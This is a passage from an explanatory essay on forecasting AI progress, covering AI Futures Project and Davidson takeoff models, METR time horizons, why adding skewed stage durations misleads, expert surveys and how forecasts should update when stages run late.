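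Estimates of the doubling time have fallen since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5. One reason was that METR's revised set of test tasks showed a faster trend than the old one. Fewer doublings also remained by then. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in the AXRP episode, worked at METR at the time and gave its latest horizon as 14 hours, at a 50% success rate. A working month is 3.6 doublings from that horizon, or 14 to 16 months at those rates. With fewer doublings left, the interval gets narrower in months, but its skew stays the same if the doubling time is as uncertain as before.

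METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. A year of progress at the historical rate would take 6 months at twice the speed, with a range from 4 to just over 9 months.

### Models that calculate how long each stage takes

For the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how many years people would need for each stage and divided by a guessed speedup. Other models calculate the length of each stage from quantities such as computing power, the number of researchers and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. This links the stage lengths automatically, because they all depend on the same quantities.

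Tom Davidson built an influential model of this kind, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how it works.

1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train artificial general intelligence, using the human brain as a guide.
2. Divide AI research into many tasks, and estimate how much more "effective compute" it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
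3. As AI takes over tasks, research gets more done. Convert that research into better software, with each improvement needing more work than the last.
4. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project says the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data. The research institute Epoch AI estimated the training requirement the same way in its GATE model, which gives 2034 with median settings. Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that GATE also includes AI's effect on the wider economy, which feeds back into AI progress.

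In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden asked what happens after AI automates AI research if computing power stays fixed. The answer depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). If research speed doubles along with efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. When *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long, so progress slows down.

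A small difference in *r* can therefore determine whether a takeoff lasts months or fades out, so the forecast of its length is extremely skewed. Suppose AI software has to double ten times. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the last, all ten take about 3.2 times as long as the first. If each takes 20% longer, they take about 26 times as long as the first.

### The AI Futures Model's three stages

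In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its two AI 2027 models with a single model of both the period before coding automation and the takeoff afterwards. The group divides the forecast into three stages but uses the same equations throughout.

| Stage | Milestone that ends it | What mainly decides its length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated coder: a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | How fast effective compute grows, and how much an automated coder needs |
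| 2 | Superhuman AI researcher: AI also matches the best human researcher's judgement, so human researchers are obsolete | How much automated coding speeds up research, and how good AI already is at research judgement |
| 3 | No fixed end, but superintelligence arrives on the way: AI twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional | Whether AI's research judgement improves faster than ideas get harder to find |

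The group calls this judgement "research taste". It includes choosing which experiments to run, interpreting the results and setting the direction of the work. In the model, programmers and AI coding systems carry out experiments together, but they also need computing power. Even unlimited coding would speed up research only so far, because computing power would then limit the experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so the group expects it to drive any very fast takeoff.

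For the first stage, the December version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon needs less extra effective compute than the one before. If each doubling needs 99% as much as the last, the trend is barely distinguishable from an exponential one over the doublings that matter. Kwa calculated that plausible values of this percentage could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential trend and changed nothing else, his forecast moved about five years later, to 2034.

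The third stage works much like Davidson and Houlden's model, with research taste in place of software efficiency. At the group's median settings, each doubling of software efficiency requires total research to double about 0.315 times, while better taste doubles research speed about 0.248 times. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.27, so total research must double 1.27 times, or grow by a factor of 2.4, for research speed to double once. Each doubling of speed therefore needs 2.4 times as much additional research as the last, but research is only twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 20% longer. Improvements in taste alone can't produce an accelerating takeoff at these settings.

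In Lifland and Kokotajlo's model, some uncertain settings affect the benefits of automation both before and after an automated coder arrives. They also specified correlations between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. As a result, takeoff tends to be faster in runs where the automated coder arrives sooner. In 17% of all simulated runs, each doubling of research speed takes less than 70% as long as the last, which is about as aggressive as the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%.

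Lifland links the stages because, if companies automate coding within a year, they evidently did not need much extra computing power or algorithmic progress to do it, so the remaining steps will probably not need much either. Kokotajlo was not sure that he agreed. If the automated coder comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and the takeoff might be very quick. Under Lifland's assumption, slow stages tend to occur together, which lengthens the tail of late dates. The date of superintelligence would be less uncertain if a faster takeoff instead offset part of a late start.

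### Three ways of dating the automated coder

The weakest part of the December model was the time horizon that an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month might be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, which is more than ten doublings, or about three and a half years at four months per doubling. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the effective compute at which coding becomes automated.

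Their preferred method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI makes no difference, grows roughly exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives roughly May 2028.

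The next table repeats the calculation with other figures that the three forecasters mention.

| Current uplift | Doubling time (months) | Uplift needed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 44 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where the equivalent uncertainty shifts the date by years. But the date depends heavily on the current uplift. The lowest estimate, 1.04, comes from a METR study that METR believes underestimated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between such studies and surveys of Anthropic staff, whose answers averaged about 4 in April and were probably too high.

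The third method uses revenue. The forecasters fit a curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to a general index of AI capability, and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the index, which took about a year. Lifland and colleagues expected revenue growth to slow, with a median forecast of five- to sevenfold a year.

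Each forecaster gave a weight to each method, and the overall forecast mixes the three sets of simulated dates in those proportions. The final range therefore reflects the differences between methods. If one method gives 2028 and another gives 2034, for example, the mixed forecast covers both years, while averaging the two dates would give only 2031.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him almost the same answer, and became somewhat more confident in it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods differ only in how they set the level of effective compute at which the automated coder arrives. They share the rest of the model, including the growth of computing power. The forecasters also chose the settings themselves, and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen ones that confirmed their views.

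### Median inputs, median dates and median gaps

A forecaster can save time by running a model once with every input at its median. This gives exactly the median date if the date depends on a single uncertain input and always moves in one direction as that input increases. In the time-horizon calculation, for instance, the median doubling time gives the median arrival date. With several uncertain inputs, the single run can give a date far from the median of the simulations, and the AI Futures Project now lists the two results separately.

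Davidson's model, for example, gave 2040 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence with his chosen settings, while the median of his simulations was 2043. The simulations gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2029 and a more than 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2100. The single run doesn't show that range. Its date is also earlier than the median, just as adding the medians of right-skewed stages gives a date earlier than the median of their total.

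Some inputs have no meaningful median. In the AI 2027 model that extended the time-horizon trend, Lifland thought exponential and faster-than-exponential growth equally likely. With median settings, the model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 under the faster curve and September 2028 under the exponential one. The median of the full simulation fell between them, in August 2027. No typical curve lies between the two kinds of growth, so a forecaster who wants a single run has to pick one.

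A single run at median settings differs most from the full simulation when the model has a threshold. At the December 2025 median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, so the run shows no acceleration from taste alone. In 38% of the simulated runs, however, successive doublings get faster, and a reader who saw only the median run would miss this possible takeoff. The median run can also make a fast takeoff look too likely. If a fast takeoff requires three independent bottlenecks to be absent, and each has a 70% chance of being absent, the median run has no bottlenecks, but only 34% of simulated runs avoid all three.

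Subtracting one median date from another also gives a misleading estimate of the time between them. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median date for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work was about three years after his median date for an automated coder, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. He attributed the difference to adding two waits with long tails.

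Davidson's simulations show the same effect and confirm that the means do add. The table compares the dates by which AI could automate 20% and 100% of the tasks in the economy.

| Figure from the simulations | 20% of tasks | 100% of tasks | Difference between the dates (years) | Time between them, measured within each run (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Mean | 2046.5 | 2051.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

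The difference between the mean dates matches the mean gap almost exactly. These means leave out part of the tail because the results stop at 2100. The median gap is two years shorter than the difference between the median dates, so anyone who wants to know how long a takeoff will last needs the median of the gaps measured within each run.

### Steps that no run contains

A simulated distribution covers only the uncertainty that its builders included. If the model leaves out a step, so does every run, including the slowest 1%.

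Omitted steps matter most when AI is fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, says that if a share *f* of a job becomes nearly instant, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times faster. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 99% makes it only 100 times faster, because the remaining 1% takes as long as before. Suppose a stage would take people 48 months and AI works 25 times as fast, so the stage takes just under two months. If AI can't speed up three of the 48 months, such as time spent waiting for a training run, the stage takes 3 + 45/25, or 4.8 months. A forecaster who overlooked those three months, about 6% of the original work, would underestimate the duration by a factor of 2.5.

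Lifland and colleagues made an omission of this kind. Until August 2026, their model applied software improvements immediately during the takeoff, although a company has to train a new system before it can benefit from them. They added the training time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely, and warned that they might have made similar omissions elsewhere.

Real research has more steps that depend on one another than the model does. To allow for this, Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts that month, gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for takeoff, the time from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at almost everything. This cuts the chance of a takeoff shorter than six months by a quarter, for example from 20% to 15%. A median longer than six months does not change, and the mean rises by at most a month and a half.

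Halstead also corrected the long end of the distribution. The model does not include AI that speeds up chip design and production, which would make a very long takeoff less plausible. He therefore gave the takeoff in each run a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, each with equal probability. This halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer than ten years by three quarters.

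Halstead also wanted a later date for the automated coder than the model produced. He gave more weight to the runs that matched his own forecast, rather than adding a fixed delay to every run. Each run kept its own takeoff length, which preserved the link between the stages. If late arrival goes with slow takeoff in the model, his forecast therefore shifted towards slower takeoffs as well.

### Adjusting the results by judgement

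All the forecasters changed the model's output by hand. The table shows the main changes they published.

| Forecaster | What the model gave | After adjustment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder: median late 2030, 90th percentile 2062 | Median mid-2032, 90th percentile 2085 | Unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of data |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder | 60% | Automation of hardware and the wider economy |
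| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | His median for the automated coder | Same median, with a wider range on both sides | Considerations pointing both ways |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, nearly 90% by 2035 | 60% and 80% | The model seemed too confident |

After Lifland's changes, his 80% interval for the automated coder ran from mid-2027, five years before his median, to 2085, more than 50 years after it. He moved the median for AI that matches top experts the other way, from the model's date of about mid-2036 to January 2035, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

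(These figures show how forecasters adjust a model. Their forecasts of November 2026 are much earlier.)

The 90th percentile is probably the least reliable figure in such a forecast. The model can run for decades, but the AI Futures Project says that it would not confidently extend the time-horizon trend for thirty years. It uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. A simulated date in the 2060s therefore comes from equations that their builders do not trust that far ahead. This affects the median less than the mean, because the median depends only on the share of runs that arrive before it, while the mean depends on the exact dates of the latest runs.

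### Does the simulation make guesses look precise?

The AI Futures Model has 33 settings. According to the group, data support only some of them, and the rest are intuitive guesses. A critic could reasonably say that thousands of random draws from guesses produce nothing better than a guess, and that attaching a percentage to a date makes the guess look like a measurement. Lifland accepts part of this criticism. When Filan suggested that other people's intuitions might fit the past just as well and delay the result to 2045, Lifland replied that forecasting depends on intuition until people agree on a trend to extend.

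Running a simulation more times reduces random error but does not improve the inputs. With 5,000 runs, the random error in a probability of 70% is less than one percentage point, yet Halstead then moved such a figure by ten points on judgement alone. Publishing the result to the nearest month or percentage point would therefore be misleading.

The shape of the model is also a guess, and simulations usually hold it fixed. For example, a physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project post disputed the group's argument that time horizons must eventually become infinite. People do only about ten years of software work in a career, so AI with a longer horizon than that would surpass them even if its horizon were finite. Chess programs have been far better than people for years without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. A forecaster can represent this disagreement by giving each curve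 a probability, as Lifland did in April 2025, but can include only curves that somebody has thought of.

Kwa tested whether a much simpler model gives a similar answer. His model has eight settings and no time horizons, and in it AI never automates all research. The share of research that AI automates follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. He put that share at between a quarter and a half at the start of 2026. To go from 50% to 99%, effective compute must grow by a factor of about 1,000 on his most optimistic setting and about 240 million on his most pessimistic one. At his rates for January 2026, software and computing power together raise effective compute 13-fold a year, so this would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. In his full model, research also speeds up as AI automates more of it, and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

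The similar result is some evidence that the complications in the larger model do not drive its conclusions. It is not independent confirmation, because Kwa took his settings partly from other forecasting models and used computing growth close to the group's. His range of dates is also narrower than it should be. He drew each setting from a triangular distribution, which excludes any value beyond its end points, and he drew the settings independently, so runs rarely combine several slow values. He notes that dates after 2036 need both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. His conclusion that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it, therefore depends partly on how he drew the settings.

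The best argument for simulation is that other people can change a setting in a published model and see how much the date moves. Kwa did this and found that one curve setting could shift the forecast by two decades, which a bare estimate that automated coders will arrive in about 2030 could not have shown. That finding led the group to look for measures that depend less on the setting.

A forecaster can also use past changes to a model as a rough measure of what its distribution leaves out. When the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model in December, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The group said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The biggest correction, about two years, came from lowering the estimated effect of AI on research before full coding automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing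 returns. The old forecast's percentiles did not account for the chance of that mistake, so a range of several years on either side of any such median is a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty than the sampling error.

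## When does adding stages make a forecast too late?

Adding stage durations can also make a forecast too late if the team can skip a stage, work on several at once, finish a stage in more than one way, or work faster toward the end. When stage durations are moderately skewed, this error can be larger than the shortfall from adding medians.

### Stages that overlap, and stages nobody needs

Two twelve-month stages take 24 months if the second starts when the first ends. If the second can start halfway through the first, they take 18 months, and if one piece of work does the job of both, they take 12.

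Technology forecasters often divide the path by ability, but one better AI system may improve several abilities at once. If they add up how long each ability would take on its own, they count the shared work several times. In the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland guarded against this by defining each gap as what AI still lacks after crossing the earlier ones. The rough calculation that gave a median of 30 months for crossing his six gaps in sequence gives a median of about 13 months for crossing all six at the same time.

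In the newer model from the AI Futures Project, the stages partly overlap. AI gets better at research judgement while companies are still automating coding, so part of the second stage is over before the first one ends.

Forecasters also list stages that turn out to be unnecessary. In the design, build and test project, each stage most likely takes two months but takes 3.2 on average, so the plan is six months and the average total is 9.6. If each stage also had a three-in-eight chance of being unnecessary, perhaps because the team could buy what it had expected to make, the average total would be six months. A lognormal distribution gives no chance of a zero duration, so a forecaster has to add that chance separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, gave the first stage of their takeoff forecast a 15% chance of taking no time.

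### Several routes to the same result

Merge bias delays a step that can't start until several parallel paths have finished. If only one of the paths has to finish, the step tends to start earlier than expected. For example, suppose two independent lines of research could each produce the same result, and their durations are normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation. On average, the result arrives 0.56 standard deviations before the expected date of either line, and it would arrive the same amount after that date if both had to finish.

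The gain from having several routes is larger when durations are skewed, because a long delay happens only if every route runs into trouble. For a lognormal stage with a median of one year and a sigma of 1, a second independent route cuts the average from 1.65 years to 0.79, and the chance of waiting more than 3.6 years from 10% to 1%. If each route instead follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 1 and a minimum of one month, its mean duration is infinite, but the earlier of two independent routes takes two months on average.

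This benefit is easy to overstate because routes often share researchers, funding and obstacles. If two routes always finish at the same time, the second adds nothing. The benefit also depends on people pursuing the routes at the same time. If they try the second only after giving up on the first, the total includes the time they spent on both.

### Later stages that go faster

Finishing one stage can make later ones quicker, as when a team writes its testing software early and uses it for the rest of the project. The AI 2027 forecasts allowed for this by dividing the time for later work by a growing speedup from AI. If each of five one-year stages makes all later work 25% faster, the chain takes about 3.4 years instead of five. This correction applies only to durations estimated at today's pace. An estimate of the fourth stage that assumes the tools people would have by then already includes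 the speedup.

The next table applies each of these changes to five lognormal stages, each with a median of one year. Adding the medians gives five years in every case.

| How the five stages fit together | Average total, sigma 0.5 (years) | Average total, sigma 1 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 5.67 | 8.24 |
| Two run side by side | 4.85 | 7.45 |
| Two turn out to be a single stage | 4.53 | 6.59 |
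| Each has a 30% chance of being unnecessary | 3.97 | 5.77 |
| Each makes all later work 25% faster | 3.81 | 5.54 |
| Each has two independent routes | 4.10 | 3.95 |

With a sigma of 0.5, any one of these changes makes the five-year estimate too late on average. With a sigma of 1, only alternative routes do, although the speedup lowers the median total to about 4.7 years by the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation. Alternative routes are also the only change for which more uncertainty shortens the total, because a wider range of durations makes it more likely that one of the two routes finishes early.

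### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a similar error with probabilities, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy. A writer lists many things that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a very small number. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him a 2% chance of winning it. Six stages with even odds multiply to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

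His main objection, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that a forecaster must judge each stage assuming every earlier one has succeeded. A candidate who has already won most of the delegates is much stronger than he looked the summer before, so the later stages are more likely to succeed than they seemed at the start.

Forecasters may also hesitate to give probabilities that high. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implies roughly an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, and both figures would have sounded overconfident without market odds to support them. Underestimates like these compound over many stages. If each of ten stages has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%, but a forecaster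 who gives each stage 80% would get only 11%.

Yudkowsky's critics reply that multiplying any number of conditional probabilities is correct. They say the mistakes lie in the individual numbers or in treating optional stages as required, and some complain that the label "multiple-stage fallacy" lets people dismiss an estimate without finding any such mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite error, in which a writer makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18%. If the writer gives each route a 5% chance, the result is 40%.

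Multiplying probabilities that are too low makes an event look too unlikely, while adding most likely durations makes it look too soon. Suppose a project has five independent lognormal stages, each with a median of one year and a sigma of 1. The chance of finishing all five within five years is about 26%. A planner who treats the sum of the medians as the median total gets 50%, because this ignores the long right tails. A planner who multiplies the chances that each stage finishes within its own year gets 3%, because this ignores that a quick stage can make up for a slow one.

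### What people do when they split a task

Skew makes a sum of most likely durations too short, but people may also change their estimates when they divide the work. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes one of Kruger and Evans's 2004 studies, in which people predicted how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they planned to buy for gave longer estimates than those who answered directly. Kruger and Evans concluded that people don't naturally think of all the parts of a task, so a list reminds them of work they would have missed.

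In that study, people gave one estimate for the whole job. Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, tested what happens when people estimate each part and someone adds the estimates, which is closer to forecasting by stages. They gave 40 students six short office jobs, such as proofreading three pages or delivering eight letters. Each student scheduled three jobs separately and the other three as a single block, then did all six. Another 40 students did the same with longer jobs. The table gives average times in minutes.

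| Jobs | Separate estimates, added | One estimate for the block | Actual time (separate group, block group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: proofreading, letters, river reports | 24.1 | 16.1 | 15.1, 14.5 |
| Short: bills, candy bar, sorting papers | 22.1 | 17.9 | 12.1, 12.8 |
| Longer: proofreading, report, looking up contacts | 77.3 | 59.6 | 77.5, 85.5 |
| Longer: bills, sorting papers, library search | 84.7 | 59.0 | 76.6, 71.6 |

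The separate estimates always added up to more than the block estimates, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant for the second set of short jobs. For the short jobs, the sums were 60% and 83% too long, while the block estimates were much closer. For the longer jobs, the sums were almost exactly right in one case and 11% too long in the other, while the block estimates were 30% and 18% too short.

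Forsyth and Burt attribute the excess for short jobs to rounding. Of the 160 estimates in the first experiment, 73% were round numbers such as multiples of five minutes, and a three-minute job gets too much time if the smallest round number people use is five. Rounding is probably not the whole explanation. In a later experiment, published in 2008, people marked their estimates on a time line instead of writing a number, and splitting the work still lengthened the total estimate.

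A technology forecaster could make the same mistake on a larger scale by giving every stage at least six months. Each small step added to the list would then lengthen the forecast, regardless of how much work it required. But the experiments don't show that this extra time would offset the skew of long projects. The students' actual times for three longer jobs averaged 78 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 14, so nobody came close to a tenfold overrun. In a review of earlier studies that Forsyth and Burt reanalysed, people underestimated 10 of the 18 tasks that took less than an hour, and 11 of the 13 that took a day or more.

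Thinking about a task's parts does not always lengthen an estimate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Those reminded about adding italics and bold, which is quick, gave shorter estimates than those who read no reminder. In their second study, with 101 students who imagined getting ready for a date, reminders about an early step led to longer estimates than reminders about the last one. Reminders of steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

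Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, surveyed online workers and found no evidence that breaking up a to-do list reduced their optimism. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, found in five studies that listing the steps had less effect on estimates for tasks in the distant future. Technology forecasts are mostly about the distant future, so splitting them into stages probably has less effect than it did in Forsyth and Burt's office study.

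### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

Two descriptions of nearly the same milestone produced a much larger gap in a survey of AI researchers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not whether companies would adopt it.

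Each person surveyed gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions. In the average, the chance of machines doing every task reached 50% in 2047, but the chance of their doing every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, were much closer together.

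The gap also appeared in other years. The 2022 estimates were 2060 and 2164. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of automating all labour within 122 years.

Before answering about all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Going through particular jobs may have led them to a later date, much as separate estimates lengthened the students' totals. Grace and colleagues consider this possible but say they do not know what causes the gap. The questions also differed in that only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought more about physical work when they read "occupations", or answered about adoption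 despite the instructions.

We can't tell from the survey whether the order of the questions matters, because everyone who answered about all occupations had answered about single ones first. Testing this would require randomizing the order. Forecasts can also differ greatly with the format of the question, even when it doesn't list any parts. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the probabilities for fixed years. For machines doing every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second.

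Even if the list of jobs did cause the later date, that date may be at least as accurate as the earlier one. Full automation happens only when the last occupation is automated, so people will answer too early if they forget the hardest jobs, and may answer too late if they think only about those.

In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey said that results from a 2024 wave were "coming soon". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer project that surveys experts every month, but it also had a wording problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, first presented 23% as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, according to an exchange under the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI best matched the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism.

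### Have AI milestones come early?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that AI results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. In the panel's survey of November and December 2025, the median expert thought that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark.

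Researchers had been revising their dates before that, mostly in the same direction. Grace and colleagues had also asked about 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, 32 of which had been in the 2022 survey too. Between the two surveys, the forecasts for 21 of the 32 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. The date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier in that one year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should revise about as often in one direction as the other, so a string of large revisions towards earlier dates suggests the original dates were too late.

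The record for human-level AI is more mixed. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks these three forecasters have held up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said, although Moravec's first date was clearly too early. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, which now looks late. All of these forecasts compared computing power with the brain's instead of adding up stages.

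A list of milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast also gives a biased picture. If AI reaches a milestone before its forecast date of 2050, the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2050 has passed. To score the forecasts fairly, one would take every milestone in the set and check, at a fixed date, whether AI had reached about the share that the forecasts implied.

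### Do early arrivals refute the argument from skew?

They are evidence about the stage durations, or about whether the stages were really separate and necessary. They don't refute the arithmetic, which only gives the total that follows from a set of durations. The panel's forecasters predicted benchmark scores directly and did not have to add anything, so their errors bear on how well forecasters judge the difficulty of a task, not on how to combine stages.

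Early arrivals are also normal under a right-skewed forecast, because the most likely outcome comes before the median. A lognormal stage with a sigma of 1 has a 16% chance of taking less than 37% of its median duration. In April 2025, Lifland's preferred model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, with 2027 as the most likely year. An arrival in 2027 would fit that forecast well, even though it would come before the median.

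Skew cannot explain every early arrival. If a forecaster gives a milestone a median wait of 18 years and a sigma of 1, the chance of an arrival within two years is only 1.4%. A sigma of 1.5 raises it to 7%. An arrival that early would suggest that the forecaster had misjudged the task. Likewise, the simplest explanation for the benchmark results that outpaced most forecasters is that the forecasters overestimated how hard the tests were for AI.

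A forecaster who learns that the assumed stages are too long should shorten them and keep the allowance for skew. Suppose the five lognormal stages with a sigma of 1 turn out to be half as long as assumed. The sum of their medians falls from 5 years to 2.5, and the average total falls from 8.2 years to 4.1. Keeping the old stage lengths and dropping the allowance for skew would give 5 years, which is later than the new average but too early for any project whose stages had been judged correctly.

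## How should the forecast change when a stage runs late or early?

Once a stage has run for a year without finishing, the forecaster can rule out durations under a year and has to estimate the remaining time from the longer ones. If the distribution has a thick tail, the expected remaining time can grow as the stage continues. A late stage is also a reason to expect later stages to run late, but only if the delays share a cause.

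### Time still to go

Suppose a stage has a lognormal duration with a median of 12 months and a sigma of 1, and it is still unfinished after 12 months. At the start, it had a 50% chance of lasting more than 12 months and a 25% chance of lasting more than 23.6 months. It therefore now has even odds of finishing within another 11.6 months, so the median remaining time is only about two weeks shorter than it was a year ago.

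The next table shows the same calculation for four distributions, each with a median of 12 months. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 3 months, and the Pareto distribution has an α of 1 and a minimum of 6 months.

| Months already spent | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 12 | 10.4 | 6 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 12 | 11.6 | 12 |
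| 24 | 0.5 | 12 | 14.5 | 24 |
| 36 | 0.3 | 12 | 17.3 | 36 |

A planner who assumes a normal distribution will expect a stage that is a year late to finish in about two weeks, and will keep expecting that for months. With an exponential distribution, the median remaining time never changes. With a lognormal, it falls slightly, to about 10 months, then rises. With a Pareto, it is always (2^(1/α) − 1) times the time already spent, so it equals the time spent when α is 1.

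The IT schedules that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied also suggest that the remaining time grows in proportion to the time already spent, though it is much shorter than in the Pareto column. On their fitted curve, which is only one plausible fit, a project that has overrun substantially has a median remaining time of about 35% of the time already spent. For a project planned for 12 months, the median is about 8 more months if it is still running after 24 months, and about 17 more if it is still running after 48.

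With any of these distributions, the expected finishing date gets later as long as the stage is unfinished. In the lognormal case, the median finish is month 12 at the start, month 24 after a year and month 38 after two years. These delays don't mean the first forecast was bad, since it already gave a 24% chance that the stage would last more than two years. The calculation uses only elapsed time, so an engineer who knows that three quarters of the tests have passed can make a better forecast.

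### When one late stage should lengthen the others

Suppose a project has five lognormal stages, each with a median of one year and a sigma of 1, and the first one took two years. If the stages are independent, the forecaster adds the extra year to the date and keeps the same forecasts for the other four stages. If the logarithms of the durations have a correlation of ρ, the median of each remaining stage is multiplied by 2^ρ. A correlation of 0.5 raises each median to 1.41 years, and with a perfect correlation the other four stages will also take two years each.

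| How the stages move | Median for the last four stages, at the start (years) | The same, after the first took two years |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Partly together (correlation 0.5) | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| In lockstep | 4.0 | 8.0 |

(The first two rows use the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation.) A stage that finishes in half its median time shortens the others by the same factors.

Each finished stage adds evidence about the stages that remain. With a correlation of 0.5, if four stages each take twice their median time, the forecast median for the fifth rises by a factor of 1.74. One late stage could be bad luck, but four in a row suggest that the team is slow or the estimates were too low.

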